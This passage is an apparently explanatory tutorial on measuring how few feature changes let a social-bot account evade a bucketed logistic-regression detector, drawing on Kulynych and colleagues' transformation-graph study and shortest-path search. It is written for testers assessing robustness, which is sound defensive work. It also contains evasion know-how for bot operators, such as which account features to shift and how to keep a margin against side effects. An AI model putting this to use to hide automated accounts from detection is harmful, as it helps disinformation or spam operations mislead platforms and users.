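# Evading a social-bot classifier by changing bucketed account features

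## How a bot classifier reads an account

A social bot is a social media account run wholly or partly by software. Platforms and researchers find these accounts with bot classifiers, which are models that label an account "bot" or "human" from measured properties called features, such as how many tweets it posted in a month, how old it is, or which apps it posts from. A bot's operator can change some of its features, and with enough changes the label switches from "bot" to "human". The fewer changes this takes, the easier the classifier is to evade. The classifier's owner can work out that number in advance.

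Definitions of a bot differ, which affects how to interpret the numbers. *The Rise of Social Bots* (2014) defines a bot as an algorithm that produces content and interacts with people on social media, trying to emulate and possibly alter their behaviour. *An in-depth characterisation of Bots and Humans on Twitter* (Gilani, Farahbakhsh and colleagues, 2017) counts any account that consistently involves automation during the period of observation, whatever its purpose. The Twitter accounts of CNN and the BBC's world news service were bots under this definition. Much automation is harmless, and *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT* (Ferrara, 2023) lists news aggregation and customer service alongside disinformation and political interference. The detector described below was trained on labels that follow the broader, automation-based definition, so "bot" here means an automated account,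 not necessarily a malicious one.

### Why detectors use account features

The first detectors were hand-written rules. Ferrara's review lists the usual signs of a bot as very frequent posting, a young account, and following far more people than follow back. Later classifiers used many of the same quantities but learned from labelled examples how much weight to give each.

Classifiers that use only profile data are appealing largely because they are fast. Yang, Varol and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable and Generalizable Social Bot Detection through Data Selection*, compared how quickly the necessary data could be collected from Twitter. The popular detector Botometer used over 1,000 features and needed an account's latest 200 tweets and recent mentions of it, which Twitter's limits allowed for at most 43,200 accounts a day per access key. The limit for profile data alone was 8.6 million accounts.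 Profile data also came attached to every tweet, so a researcher could score accounts in an old archive without requesting more data. BotometerLite, a version described in *Social Bots* (2023), uses only profile data. Simple activity counts can also work well. Le, Tran-Thanh and Lee (2022), in *Socialbots on Fire*, built a detector on little more than counts of tweets, replies and retweets and the ratios between them, and it scored around 90% on held-out accounts.

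Language models have added a second reason to use account features. Repetition and clumsy phrasing used to give bots away, but a model can now write posts without either. Katyal (2026), in *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection*, compared account and text features on 2,432 older Twitter accounts. Logistic regression labelled 89% of the accounts correctly using account features alone and 67% using text features. Katyal then rewrote the bots' tweets to match human habits in links, hashtags and capitals. The text classifier performed worse on the rewritten tweets. The account classifier's performance barely changed, which was inevitable because the rewriting affected only text. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the account classifier would perform if someone changed the account features instead.

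Katyal's argument depends on history being hard to fake, because nobody can backdate an account. This is right for account age but less convincing for the 13 of the 24 features that describe how complete the profile is or how the names are spelled, since an operator chooses nearly all of those at sign-up. *Identifying social bots via heterogeneous motifs based on Naïve Bayes model* (2025) is more pessimistic, listing both account metadata and text among the things language models can now make look human.

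### The April 2016 accounts

*Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018, revised 2019) examines in detail how to evade one small Twitter bot detector. The accounts in the study came from a dataset published in *Classification of Twitter Accounts into Automated Agents and Human Users* (Gilani, Kochmar and Crowcroft, 2017).

Gilani's team recorded Twitter's public stream during April 2016, between 2.5 and 3 million tweets a day, and picked accounts at random from four follower bands: 9 million or more, around 1 million, around 100,000, and around 1,000. They split the data this way because accounts of different popularity behave differently. Automated accounts were significantly older than human ones in the highest band, and the reverse was true in the lowest. The lowest band runs from 900 to 1,100 followers and has 1,293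 labelled accounts, 499 automated and 794 human.

Four undergraduates labeled the accounts. According to the technical report by Gilani and colleagues, each student saw an account's Twitter profile and a summary of its creation date, average tweet frequency, whether it replied to people, likes received, ratio of followers to friends (accounts it follows), and the apps it had posted from. In the lowest band, pairs of students agreed on about 90% of accounts, but BotOrNot, an earlier version of Botometer, matched their labels only 44% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. The method is somewhat circular, because the students looked at posting apps to decide which accounts were bots, and the classifier then learned to predict those decisions from posting apps.

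From this dataset Kulynych and colleagues kept twelve features:

- the numbers of tweets, retweets and replies, the total number of links in the tweets, and the amount of uploaded media in kilobytes;
- the average numbers of likes and of retweets that each tweet received;
- the account's age in days, its number of favourites (tweets it liked) and its number of list subscriptions, the last two in normalised form;
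- the categories of app it posted from, and how many apps in total.

They dropped three others: the followers-to-friends ratio, the favourites-to-tweets ratio and the average tweet frequency. They said they needed the original tweets to compute how an edit to the account would change these values, and could not obtain them for compliance reasons. The difficulty is clear for the last two, since an extra tweet changes both, but less obvious for the followers-to-friends ratio. Dropping these features may have made the detector less accurate, because the followers-to-friends ratio and tweet frequency were among the four features that appeared most often in the best-performing sets when Gilani and colleagues removed features one at a time.

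The detector uses follower count only to assign an account to a band. Gaining or losing followers within that band changes none of the detector's features, so a tester cannot change the label by editing follower count.

### From an account to a row of bits

Kulynych and colleagues first divided each of the eleven numeric features into buckets, and the detector works on these instead of the raw counts. It treats all values in the same bucket as identical. They placed the bucket edges at quantiles of the training data, so each bucket holds roughly the same number of training accounts. With 20 buckets and 1,160 accounts, that is about 58 per bucket.

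Each bucket holds the same number of accounts, so the buckets vary greatly in width. One tweet-count bucket covers values above 6 and up to 7, so it contains only the count 7. Another runs from 55.6 to 766. Most age buckets are 80 to 200 days wide, but one for old accounts spans more than two years.

The next step is one-hot encoding, which gives each bucketed feature a row of bits, one per bucket. The bit for the bucket containing the account's value is 1, and the rest are 0. The posting apps need no buckets because they are already categories. This band has six of them, which are browser, mobile, social media management, automation, marketing, and other. (Gilani's full scheme has a seventh, for news services, but there is no result to report for it in the lowest band.) Each category gets two bits, one for "used" and one for "not used", and exactly one of them is 1. A single bit could hold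 the same information, but with two, switching an app category on or off flips two bits, just as moving to a neighbouring bucket does.

Here is part of a made-up account before and after encoding. The bucket edges come from the study's published examples, with the ages rounded to whole days. A value exactly on an edge belongs to the lower bucket.

| Feature | Before | Some of its buckets | After |
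|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 18 | 13–16, 16–20, 20–27, 27–55.6 | 0 1 0 0 |
| Links | 20 | 12–16, 16–24.2, 24.2–56, 56–806 | 0 1 0 0 |
| Replies | 0 | 0–1, 1–2 | 1 0 |
| Age in days | 1,200 | 1,177–1,270, 1,270–1,384, 1,384–1,492 | 1 0 0 |
| Automation apps | used | used, not used | 1 0 |
| Mobile apps | not used | used, not used | 0 1 |

The bits for buckets not shown in the table are all 0. The whole account takes up at most 232 bits, with 20 for each of the eleven numeric features and 12 for the apps. The actual number may be smaller, because quantile edges coincide when many accounts share the same value, as they do with small counts. This step replaces the exact count of 18 tweets with a range of more than 16 and no more than 20.

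### From bits to a probability

The classifier itself is a logistic regression, about the simplest model that outputs a probability. Training gives every bit a weight. Since only one bit per feature is 1, scoring an account amounts to looking up one weight for each numeric feature and one for each app category, and adding them to a constant:

$$f = b + \sum_{j=1}^{11} w_{j,k_j} + \sum_{a=1}^{6} v_{a,s_a}$$

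Here $b$ is the constant, $k_j$ is the bucket that feature $j$ falls in, and $s_a$ records whether the account used app category $a$. If positive scores point towards "human", the sigmoid function turns the sum into a probability:

$$P(\text{human}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-f}}$$

A score of 0 gives 50% "human", the threshold between the two labels. A score of 1.1 gives 75%, and −4.4 gives 1.2%. The bots in the study's published examples start between 0.4% and 12%, or scores from about −5.6 to −2.0.

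Giving each bucket its own weight lets a linear model fit patterns that aren't straight lines. With raw counts, each extra tweet must change the score by the same amount in the same direction. With buckets, an account with 20 to 27 tweets can score as more human than one with either 16 to 20 or 27 to 55, if the training accounts show that pattern. But each weight is based on few accounts, so Kulynych and colleagues used regularisation, a penalty on large weights that limits how much a few dozen accounts can affect the model. They tried bucket counts from 5 to 100, and the version with 20 performed best.

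The dataset had 1,289 accounts, 1,160 for training and 129 for testing. The detector classified 88% of the test accounts correctly, against a baseline of 65%, presumably the score from giving every account the more common label. Gilani and colleagues had reached 88.25% in the same band using all the available features and a random forest, a more flexible model that combines many decision trees. Individual human annotators matched the final labels about 93% of the time. The simple detector therefore performed well enough for its data to be a reasonable target for an attack.

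With only 129 test accounts, chance alone could shift the 88% by five or six percentage points either way. Kulynych and colleagues describe the accounts as having under 1,000 followers, but the number of accounts is within four of the 1,293 in Gilani's lowest band. These are almost certainly the same accounts. If so, they have 900 to 1,100 followers, and an account with 50 followers falls outside the detector's training data.

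The 88% figure describes Twitter in one month of 2016, and accuracy on one collection of accounts does not carry over to another. Yang and colleagues trained classifiers on one labelled Twitter dataset at a time and tested each on the others. No dataset produced a classifier that did well on all the rest, and some pairs did worse than random ranking, as if the two sets of labels contradicted each other. They also left out account age as a feature in its own right, because it depends on when the data was collected and including it lowered accuracy in their tests. The April 2016 detector includes it. *TRACE-Bot* (2026), which presents a more recent detection system, describes methods built on static features and fixed rules as needing little computation but easy to evade, and weak against bots that imitate people closely.

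### What an attacker can know and change

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a classifier mislabel it. Here it is a bot whose features have been changed so that the detector labels it "human". Adversarial examples predate modern neural networks. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), dates demonstrations against linear spam filters, which are similar to this detector, to 2004.

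The alteration takes place in feature space, the set of all possible feature lists. This set includes lists that no real account could produce, such as one with 18 tweets and no posting app. Editing a list can also change one feature alone, while a real action can change several at once. A new tweet with a link raises both the tweet count and the link count, and if nobody likes it, the average number of likes per tweet falls.

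In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals. NIST's definition also includes the training data and the model's design, but for this detector the weights, the constant and the bucket edges are enough to score any account by hand. A black-box attacker knows none of these and can at most submit accounts and see the result, either as a score or, in the harder case, only as a label. NIST calls the cases in between gray-box, for example when an attacker knows which features the model uses but not the weights. Kulynych and colleagues assume a white-box attacker against the Twitter detector. Few real bot operators know this much, but the assumption suits a tester, who owns the model and wants to know the worst case.

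The score changes only when a feature moves into a different bucket. Suppose the operator of the made-up account posts two more tweets, bringing the month's total to 20, and nothing else about the account changes. The bits and the score stay the same. The twenty-first tweet moves the count into the next bucket, so the bit for 16–20 drops to 0, the bit for 20–27 becomes 1, and the score changes by the difference between the two weights. In the widest bucket, an account could go from 60 tweets to 700 without changing the tweet count's contribution to the score.

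The model only adds up the contributions of the features, so the size of a jump in the score is the same whatever the other features are. How much that jump changes the probability depends on where the account starts. A jump of 1 takes an account from 50% "human" to 73%, but takes an account at 1.2% only to 3.3%. A bot with a very low "human" probability therefore needs several favourable jumps, or one very large one, to be classified as human.

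Buckets also make it hard to use the standard attacks on image classifiers, which change every pixel slightly in whichever direction changes the score fastest. A slight change to a tweet count usually leaves it in the same bucket, and a slight change to the bits that encode the buckets produces values such as 0.9 of one bucket and 0.1 of the next, which describe no account. The attacker has to move in whole steps, from one bucket to its neighbour or from "used" to "not used". Kulynych and colleagues map the permitted steps as a network of feature lists, called the transformation graph.

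## Deciding which changes are allowed and how they are counted

Before searching the transformation graph, a tester has to decide what counts as success, which changes an attacker may make and how to weight each one. These decisions affect the result as much as the classifier does. Depending on them, the same bot can be one change away from a "human" label, ten changes away, or unable to reach it.

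### The goal

An attack starts from one account that the detector labels "bot", with feature list $x$. The tester looks for the cheapest altered list $x'$ whose probability of being "human" is at least some chosen level $l$:

$$x^* = \arg\min_{x' \text{ reachable from } x} C(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\text{human} \mid x') \ge l$$

$C(x, x')$ is the cost of turning $x$ into $x'$, and "reachable" means that a chain of permitted steps leads from $x$ to $x'$. Kulynych and colleagues set the level $l$ to 50% in the basic attack, where any list that just changes the label to "human" is enough, and to 75% in the high-confidence attack.

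The attacker needs a score $f$ of at least $\ln\frac{l}{1-l}$, which is 0 for the basic attack and 1.1 for the high-confidence attack. A bot rated 1.2% "human" has a score of −4.4, so it must gain 4.4 for the basic attack and 5.5 for the high-confidence attack, which is 25% more. A bot rated 12% has a score of −2.0, so it must gain 2.0 or 3.1, which is over 50% more. The higher threshold therefore increases the required gain by the largest proportion for bots that were already borderline.

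A basic attack leaves almost no margin for error. In one of the study's published examples, the account ends at 50.1% "human", so nearly any unfavourable slip in carrying out the plan would return it to a "bot" classification. The high-confidence attack leaves some room for mistakes.

*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) considers two other goals. In the first, the attacker has a fixed budget and tries to flip the label without exceeding it. In the second, the attacker compares the cost with what a successful evasion is worth. A tester who knows the minimum cost for every account can find how many accounts could evade the classifier on any given budget by counting those whose minimum falls within it.

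### Why small numerical nudges fail

Attacks on image classifiers rely on properties that account features don't have. Eykholt, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out in *URET* that an image consists of continuous numbers that can vary independently of each other. Fractional bucket bits describe no account, but the logistic regression still outputs a probability for them because it can compute a weighted sum of any numbers. Rounding the bits doesn't solve this, because it can undo the attack's changes. If the attack lowers one bit from 1 to 0.7 and raises the next from 0 to 0.3, rounding restores the original bucket.

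The same thing happens with other kinds of tabular data, which is data organised as rows of named features. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) describes using HopSkipJump, an attack designed for images, to alter records of network traffic. The attack produced values as high as 247,739 for the state of the connection, which is a categorical feature. A version with constraints produced valid records. *FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial risk models, treats a record with a broken one-hot row as invalid and doesn't count it as a realistic adversarial example.

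Invalid inputs can also mislead someone trying to fix a model. Eykholt and colleagues trained a classifier on features altered by an image-style attack, then tested it on valid adversarial inputs. Accuracy on those inputs rose only from 19% to 29%, while accuracy on ordinary inputs fell from 92% to 82%.

### Building the graph

The transformation graph avoids these problems because it contains only whole steps. Each link is an atomic change, the smallest permitted edit to a feature list. Each of the eleven numeric features can move one step in either direction (only one direction at the ends of its range), and each of the six app categories can be switched on or off, so an account has at most 28 neighbours. The whole graph has up to $20^{11} \times 2^6$ feature lists, or about $1.3 \times 10^{16}$, so a search program generates only the parts it needs.

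Every link costs 2. Kulynych and colleagues measure cost by L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between two rows of bits, and an atomic change turns one bit from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. The cost of a path is the sum of the costs of its links:

$$W(x_0 \to x_1 \to \dots \to x_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x_i - x_{i-1} \rVert_1 = 2n$$

Dividing the path cost by two therefore gives the number of changes.

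The path matters, because L1 distance alone can't tell a near bucket from a far one. Take an account that goes from 13–16 tweets to 27–55.6. Its row of tweet bits passes through four states:

| Tweets | Bits | Path cost so far |
|---|---|---|
| 13–16 | 1 0 0 0 | 0 |
| 16–20 | 0 1 0 0 | 2 |
| 20–27 | 0 0 1 0 | 4 |
| 27–55.6 | 0 0 0 1 | 6 |

The path's three changes add up to a distance of 6. Comparing only the first and last rows gives a distance of 2, the same as for a move to the next bucket. The graph has no direct edges between distant buckets, so the distance along the path measures how far the feature moved.

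Other studies define a change differently. In the graph that Kireev and colleagues use, a single link can change a feature to any other value, so the same edit is one change instead of three. Each link can have a different weight, but a plain count of links gives the number of features altered, whereas Kulynych and colleagues count buckets crossed. *CaFA* (2025), which presents an attack on neural networks for tabular data, notes that definitions of cost vary across the literature. Counts of "changes" from two studies are comparable only if both studies count the same thing.

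How to count changes to categories is also a choice. Replacing an automation app with a mobile app takes two changes in this graph, because the attacker switches one category off and another on. If an account could have only one app category at a time, a single one-hot row would be enough and the swap would take one change. Eykholt and colleagues criticise Kulynych and colleagues for basing their search on this kind of distance, which they consider unsuitable for comparing categories. The criticism is weaker for this detector because all atomic changes count equally by design, so the distance only counts changes and doesn't rank one app category as closer to another. It does, however, treat switching one app category on or off as equal to moving a feature by one bucket.

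### Minimal adversarial cost

The minimal adversarial cost of an account is the lowest path cost from its feature list to any list that meets the goal. It depends on the account, the model, the threshold and the graph. If no permitted path reaches the goal, the account has no adversarial example under those rules.

A toy example in trickster's *Guide*, the manual for the software that Kulynych and colleagues released, shows how strongly the rules affect the total change needed to evade the same detector. The detector labels an account "bot" if its tweets have received fewer likes than there are tweets. The account has 15 tweets and 5 likes. Adding a tweet, deleting a tweet or removing a like counts as 1, but adding a like counts as 10 because it takes more work. The evasion with the lowest total is to delete ten tweets, which counts as 10. If the tester forbids deletions, the operator has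 to obtain ten more likes, which counts as 100. If deletions are allowed and adding a like also counts as 1, the lowest total is 10 again, and adding likes works as well as deleting tweets.

Removing links from a graph never lowers the minimal cost, because every remaining path was already available. A tester who is unsure whether attackers can make some change can therefore allow it and treat the resulting minimal cost as a lower bound. Kireev and colleagues similarly point out that a defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, not their exact values. A model that resists attacks at those costs also resists attackers whose costs are higher.

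However, a very permissive graph can make a detector look weaker than it is. The graph may include evasions that look easy but that no operator could carry out, and the detector's owner could spend time defending against them.

### How much the continuous measure understates the cost

Kulynych and colleagues compared the minimal cost in the graph with the distance each account would need to move if every bit could take any value. For a linear model and L1 distance, the basic attack has a simple formula:

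$$r(x) = \frac{|f(x)|}{\max_i |w_i|}$$

The continuous attack with the smallest distance changes only the bit with the largest weight. If that weight were 2, a bot with a score of −4.4 could reach the threshold by raising that bit from 0 to 2.2. This distance is about the same as that of one atomic change, but no account could have a bit equal to 2.2.

The path length in the graph was up to 26 times the continuous distance for the basic attack and up to 486 times for the high-confidence attack. Treating the space as continuous therefore greatly understated how much some accounts had to change to evade the classifier.

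Both figures are maxima, and an account close to the threshold can easily produce a large ratio. An account at a continuous distance of 0.077 still has to make at least one whole change, which has a path cost of 2, so a single change gives a ratio of 26 (2 divided by 0.077). On average, the continuous distance was 2.18 across the dataset, while the basic attack took 2.2 changes, a path cost of 4.4. If the two averages cover roughly the same accounts, the typical gap is only about a factor of two.

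The figure of 486 is hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. A bot that starts below 50% has to raise its score by at least 1.1 to reach 75%. The published bots have scores no lower than about −5.6 and the average distance is 2.18, which together suggest that the largest weight is below about 2.6. The continuous distance to the 75% line would then be at least 0.4. A graph cost 486 times as large would mean roughly 100 changes, but the high-confidence attack took 3.9 changes on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7. Some accounts may have started just short of 75%, or the study may have measured the continuous distance to the 50% line in both cases. Either would make the ratio's denominator close to zero.

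The continuous distance is a poor estimate of what an attacker has to do, but it is still a lower bound, because no path through the graph can be shorter than the straight line. Some search algorithms use this bound to save time.

Constraints can also make a model look safer than it is. According to *CaFA*, earlier studies that constrained their attacks found few successful adversarial examples and concluded that the constraints make models more robust. *CaFA* reports an attack that satisfies constraints and still succeeds more often, with less effort, than the leading alternatives. Some of the apparent robustness may therefore have come from weak attacks. A search guaranteed to find the path of least effort avoids this problem, at least within its own graph.

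### Rules for each feature

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review, checks whether each attack respects limits on which features an attacker can change, what values those features can take, and how features depend on each other. Researchers enforced dependencies least often, in 28 studies, and only 13 studies covered all three constraints.

The buckets and one-hot rows ensure that each feature has a valid value. Beyond that, Kulynych and colleagues let every numeric feature increase or decrease independently of the others, although real accounts are less flexible.

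| Feature | What an operator can do | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Wait | All the monthly counts, because a new month replaces the old one |
| Tweets | Post more, post less, delete | Likes and retweets per tweet, links, media, apps |
| Retweets and replies | Add or remove | Apps, and links or media in replies |
| Links and uploaded media | Add them to posts, or remove the posts that contain them | Tweets or replies |
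| Likes and retweets per tweet | Attract reactions, or delete tweets that got few | Tweets |
| Favourites and list subscriptions | Add or remove | Probably nothing, depending on how the data were normalised |
| App categories | Start or stop posting from an app | Total number of apps |
| Total number of apps | Add or drop an app | App categories, if the app is the only one in its category |

Age is the clearest case, because it rises by one day per day and never falls, yet the study's graph includes steps in both directions. A tester can delete the downward steps but should keep the upward ones and record the waiting time for each. The made-up account from earlier is 1,200 days old and the next age bucket starts just under 1,270 days, so the account would enter that bucket after 70 days. By then the detector would be using a different month of activity, and the operator would have to reproduce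 the account's other feature values in that month.

An operator can raise or lower an account's post count, but how to lower it depends on how the detector collects its data. Gilani and colleagues counted tweets and retweets from a live stream over 30 days in April 2016, rather than over the account's lifetime. A stream captures a tweet when it is posted, so deleting it a week later needn't lower the count. The operator would have to post less in the next month instead. If the detector read the account's timeline at the moment of scoring, deleting tweets would lower the count immediately. Similarly, dropping an app lowers the app count only once the measured period contains no post from it.

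The definition of a feature also determines who can change it. In a toy example from an early version of their study, Kulynych and colleagues describe replies as those the account receives, which other people or bots have to write. Gilani and colleagues define the feature as replies the account posts, which the operator can write without anyone else's help. The data also appear to count replies separately from tweets, since one published account has at most one tweet but between 26 and 42 replies. A tester who assumed that every reply adds a tweet would link two features that are separate in this dataset.

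Other links between features are real, so an account that stops using its only automation app loses an app category and also has one app fewer in total. An account with 20 tweets and 10 likes averages 0.5 likes per tweet. Posting five more tweets that nobody likes lowers the average to 0.4, while deleting ten tweets without likes instead raises it to 1. In trickster's toy example, the account has 15 tweets and five likes. The operator has to choose which tweets to delete, because deleting a liked tweet also removes its likes. At least ten of the tweets have none, so the operator can delete those without losing any likes.

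Ignoring these links can make the count of changes too low or too high. It can be too low when an action that helps with one feature hurts another and the operator has to compensate. It can be too high when one short burst of activity changes several features. For example, two replies posted from a phone might move the reply count up a bucket and switch on the mobile category, which is two changes in the graph. The full up-and-down graph therefore gives a lower bound on the number of bucket moves, but not on the number of actions an operator has to take.

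Kireev and colleagues avoid features that depend on each other and treat the rest as independent. Eykholt and colleagues let a tester write the dependencies into their software, which then enforces them on each input it generates. A tester could also add combined links to the graph, such as one for "two replies from a phone" that changes both features at once. The tester then has to set a cost for each combined link, and dividing the path cost by two no longer gives the number of changes.

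### Editing a list and changing an account

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, describe the general gap between altered features and real objects by distinguishing feature space from problem space, which contains the objects themselves, such as programs, images or, in this case, accounts. A function $\varphi$ turns an object $z$ into its feature list $x = \varphi(z)$. Working back from a feature list to an account is difficult because many accounts share one list and some lists belong to no account.

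An attacker plans an edit $\delta$ to the feature list, but can only act on the account, through a sequence of actions $T$. The result is usually a little different from the plan:

$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta + \eta$$

The extra term $\eta$ stands for side-effect features, the unplanned changes that come with real actions. Suppose the made-up account, which has no replies and posts only from an automation app, has its operator write two replies to reach the 1–2 reply bucket. If the operator writes them in a browser, the browser category also switches on and the total number of apps rises from one to two. If the replies contain two links, the link count goes from 20 to 22, but the score doesn't change because both values are in the same bucket. Many small side effects have no effect on the score for this reason, but when a value is near the edge of its bucket, even a small change can move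 it into another one.

Pierazzi and colleagues list four things that an attack on real objects has to respect:

- the available actions, since an operator can write a reply but can't backdate an account;
- the object's purpose, so a bot that exists to post advertisements still has to post them;
- plausibility to a person who inspects the result;
- any automatic checks or clean-up that take place before the classifier sees the data.

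The transformation graph covers part of the first item and none of the other three. A path that removes most of a promotional bot's links may get the bot past the detector but defeat its purpose.

Side effects are another reason to run the high-confidence attack. Unplanned changes can raise or lower the score, and the attacker usually can't predict which, so they could undo an attack that lands just over the threshold. An account at 75% can lose up to 1.1 points of score before the label switches back.

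Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a successful edit in feature space is necessary for a successful attack on the real object, but not sufficient. If a tester searches a graph that includes everything an operator could do and finds no path to a "human" classification, no real version of that account can be classified as human. The guarantee fails if the graph leaves out a change that operators can make. If the tester finds a path, evasion might be possible, but the tester still has to check whether real actions can produce it.

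They also give a sufficient condition, which is that the attacker knows actions that produce any permitted feature edit exactly. This rarely holds for a whole account, but it may hold for features such as favourites and list subscriptions, which an operator can change without posting. A tester can run a second search using only features like these. Any path it finds is much closer to a practical attack than one from the full graph.

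The gap between lists and objects slows attackers down but may not stop them. Pierazzi and colleagues attacked an Android malware detector that, like the Twitter detector, was a linear model over bits. They added pieces of harmless apps to malicious ones and, despite the side effects, produced thousands of evasive apps in a few minutes each on average. This shows that side effects alone are weak protection, though evasion may be harder for bots, because accounts differ from apps and automation can't remove the wait for an account to age.

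### Equal steps, unequal effort

Each atomic change costs 2, but the amount of work behind it varies enormously. The edges in the study's published examples give the following ranges, all for one change:

| Step | Least work | Most work |
|---|---|---|
| Replies, 0–1 to 1–2 | 1 reply | 2 replies |
| Retweets, 19–32 to 12–19 | 1 fewer | 13 fewer |
| Tweets, 55.6–766 to 27–55.6 | 1 fewer | 711 fewer |
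| Links, 56–806 to 24.2–56 | 1 fewer | 750 fewer |
| Age, 1,177–1,270 to 1,270–1,384 days | Under a day | About 92 days |

An account with 56 tweets has to lose one to drop out of the top tweet bucket, and an account with 766 has to lose 711, but the graph records either drop as one change.

The maximum effort for a single step depends on the width of the bucket the account is leaving, so a step and its reverse can require very different amounts of work. Going down from the 55.6–766 bucket can take hundreds of deletions, while going up into it from 27–55.6 takes at most 28 new tweets. Direction can also matter because writing a reply takes more thought than deleting one, and attracting a like requires somebody else. Kireev and colleagues therefore allow increases and decreases in the same feature to have different costs. In a separate experiment, Kulynych and colleagues replace equal steps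 with dollar prices.

The minimum number of changes is still useful because it shows how many separate boundaries lie between a bot and a "human" label, without requiring guesses about how much work each change takes. But the path with the fewest changes may not take the least work. A search that counts only steps would choose one step that removes 711 tweets over two steps that each add one reply. If the tester keeps each feature's raw value beside its bucket, they can convert a path into posts, deletions and days after the search, or use those amounts to weight the changes beforehand.

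### How the number of buckets affects the count

Since the bucket edges are quantiles, one step moves an account past a fixed share of the training accounts. With 20 buckets, each step covers about 5% of them. Moving a feature from the median to the 75th percentile crosses a quarter of the accounts, which takes one step with 5 buckets, about five steps with 20, and about 25 with 100. The real edit is the same each time. (Features with many tied values, such as small reply counts, behave differently, because once each whole number has its own bucket, extra buckets add nothing.)

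Switching an app category on or off always counts as one change, however many buckets the numeric features have. With more buckets, shifting a numeric feature by the same amount takes more changes, so a search for the fewest changes will tend to switch apps instead. The number of buckets can therefore affect which features appear to be the detector's weak points, as well as how many changes an evasion takes.

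Changing the number of buckets also changes the detector, because each bucket has its own weight and the model must be retrained. The new model has different jumps in weight between neighbouring buckets. Each weight is estimated from about 232 training accounts with 5 buckets, but only about 12 with 100 buckets. A difference in minimal cost between the two versions would therefore reflect both a real difference in robustness and a difference in step size.

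Kireev and colleagues describe another effect of coarse steps. If a model reads raw numbers and the tester tries only a few values of each, the search is quicker but can miss a cheaper adversarial example between those values. This doesn't apply to scores in the April 2016 detector, because the buckets are part of the model. It would apply if a tester used the same 20 buckets to attack a model that reads exact counts.

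Tests of detectors with different bucket counts can be compared only if they measure changes in units that don't depend on the buckets, such as posts written, posts removed and days waited.

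## Finding the smallest set of changes

Once a tester has chosen the permitted changes and their costs, finding an account's minimal adversarial cost is a shortest-path problem. Several standard search methods can solve it, but they differ in how much of the graph they examine, and only some guarantee finding the lowest-cost path.

An invented detector with four features is small enough to solve by hand. Its score is the log-odds of "human", with a constant of 0.25 and these weights:

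| Feature | Start | One change | Two changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies, low to high | −0.8 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Tweets, high to low | −0.6 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Age, young to old | −0.5 | −0.4 | +0.9 |
| Automation app, used to not used | −0.9 | +0.3 | – |

The account starts with the values in the "Start" column, so its score is 0.25 − 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.5 − 0.9 = −2.55, or 7% "human". The score must rise by 2.55 to reach 50%. Each change has a weight of 2, as in the Twitter graph. This account's graph has 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 feature lists.

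The obvious approach is to repeatedly make the single change that raises the score most. Dropping the automation app adds 1.2, the first step in replies adds 0.7 and the first step in tweets adds 0.6. These changes bring the score to −0.05, just short of the threshold, and a fourth change, worth 0.2, takes it over.

Three changes are enough. Dropping the app and moving age up two buckets raises the score by 1.2 + 0.1 + 1.3 = 2.6, to 0.05, or 51% "human". The step-by-step approach misses this plan because the first age step gains only 0.1, so it never reaches the second, which gains 1.3. A tester who relied on this approach would report four changes instead of three and make the detector look harder to evade than it is.

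### Uniform-cost search

Uniform-cost search avoids this mistake by examining feature lists in order of cost, lowest first. The program keeps a queue of lists that it has reached but not yet examined. It takes out the lowest-cost list and checks whether it meets the goal. If it doesn't, the program "expands" the list by adding its neighbours to the queue with their costs. The program also records which lists it has expanded, so it doesn't expand them again when it reaches them by another path.

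When a "human" list leaves the queue, every list with a lower cost has already left and failed the check, so no path to a "human" list costs less. This argument depends on when the program checks each list. Helmert (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, checks each item as it leaves the queue and advises against checking earlier. The toy detector in trickster's manual, where adding a like costs 10 and deleting a tweet costs 1, shows why. An account with six tweets and five likes becomes "human" once the two numbers match, so either change is enough. A program that stopped at the first "human" list it generated might add the like and report a cost of 10 instead of 1. When all changes cost the same, as in the Twitter graph, checking early does no harm.

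On the four-feature example, uniform-cost search expands the starting list, the 4 lists one change away and the 9 lists two changes away. Only one of the 13 lists three changes away is classified as "human". The search may reach it first, last or somewhere in between, so it expands between 14 and 26 lists in total.

Uniform-cost search is logically equivalent to Dijkstra's algorithm, the best-known shortest-path algorithm. In *Dijkstra's Algorithm versus Uniform Cost Search or a Case Against Dijkstra's Algorithm*, Felner argues that uniform-cost search is easier to understand and implement and needs less time and memory. The textbook form of Dijkstra's algorithm is impractical here because it starts by putting every node in the queue, and the Twitter graph has far too many nodes.

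Even so, the number of lists grows quickly with each extra change. These are the most that the Twitter graph can contain within a given distance of one account:

| Changes | Feature lists within that distance |
|---|---|
| 2 | 418 |
| 3 | 4,002 |
| 4 | 28,701 |
| 5 | 164,865 |
| 6 | 792,064 |

A computer can therefore easily complete a search that ends after two changes, but it may have to examine hundreds of thousands of lists if six changes are needed.

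The original 2018 version of the study by Kulynych and colleagues makes the search look much harder than it is. Their toy detector has two features, account age and replies, and each move raises or lowers one of them by one. With four possible moves at each point and up to 30 moves, they count $4^{30}$ nodes, or about $10^{18}$, and estimate that a full search would take 36 years at one nanosecond per node. But $4^{30}$ is the number of paths, and many paths lead to the same account. Adding a day and then a reply, for example, gives the same result as adding a reply and then a day. A search that records which accounts it has expanded needs to expand each one only once. Each feature can end at most 30 above or below its starting value, so there are at most 61 × 61 = 3,721 distinct accounts, and the search would take under four microseconds at the same speed.

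### A lower bound on the remaining cost

Uniform-cost search uses the classifier's score only to check whether a list has reached the goal. If two lists have the same path cost, it gives one scoring −2.45 the same priority as one scoring −0.05. A search could skip much of this work by using the minimum remaining cost from each list to the threshold.

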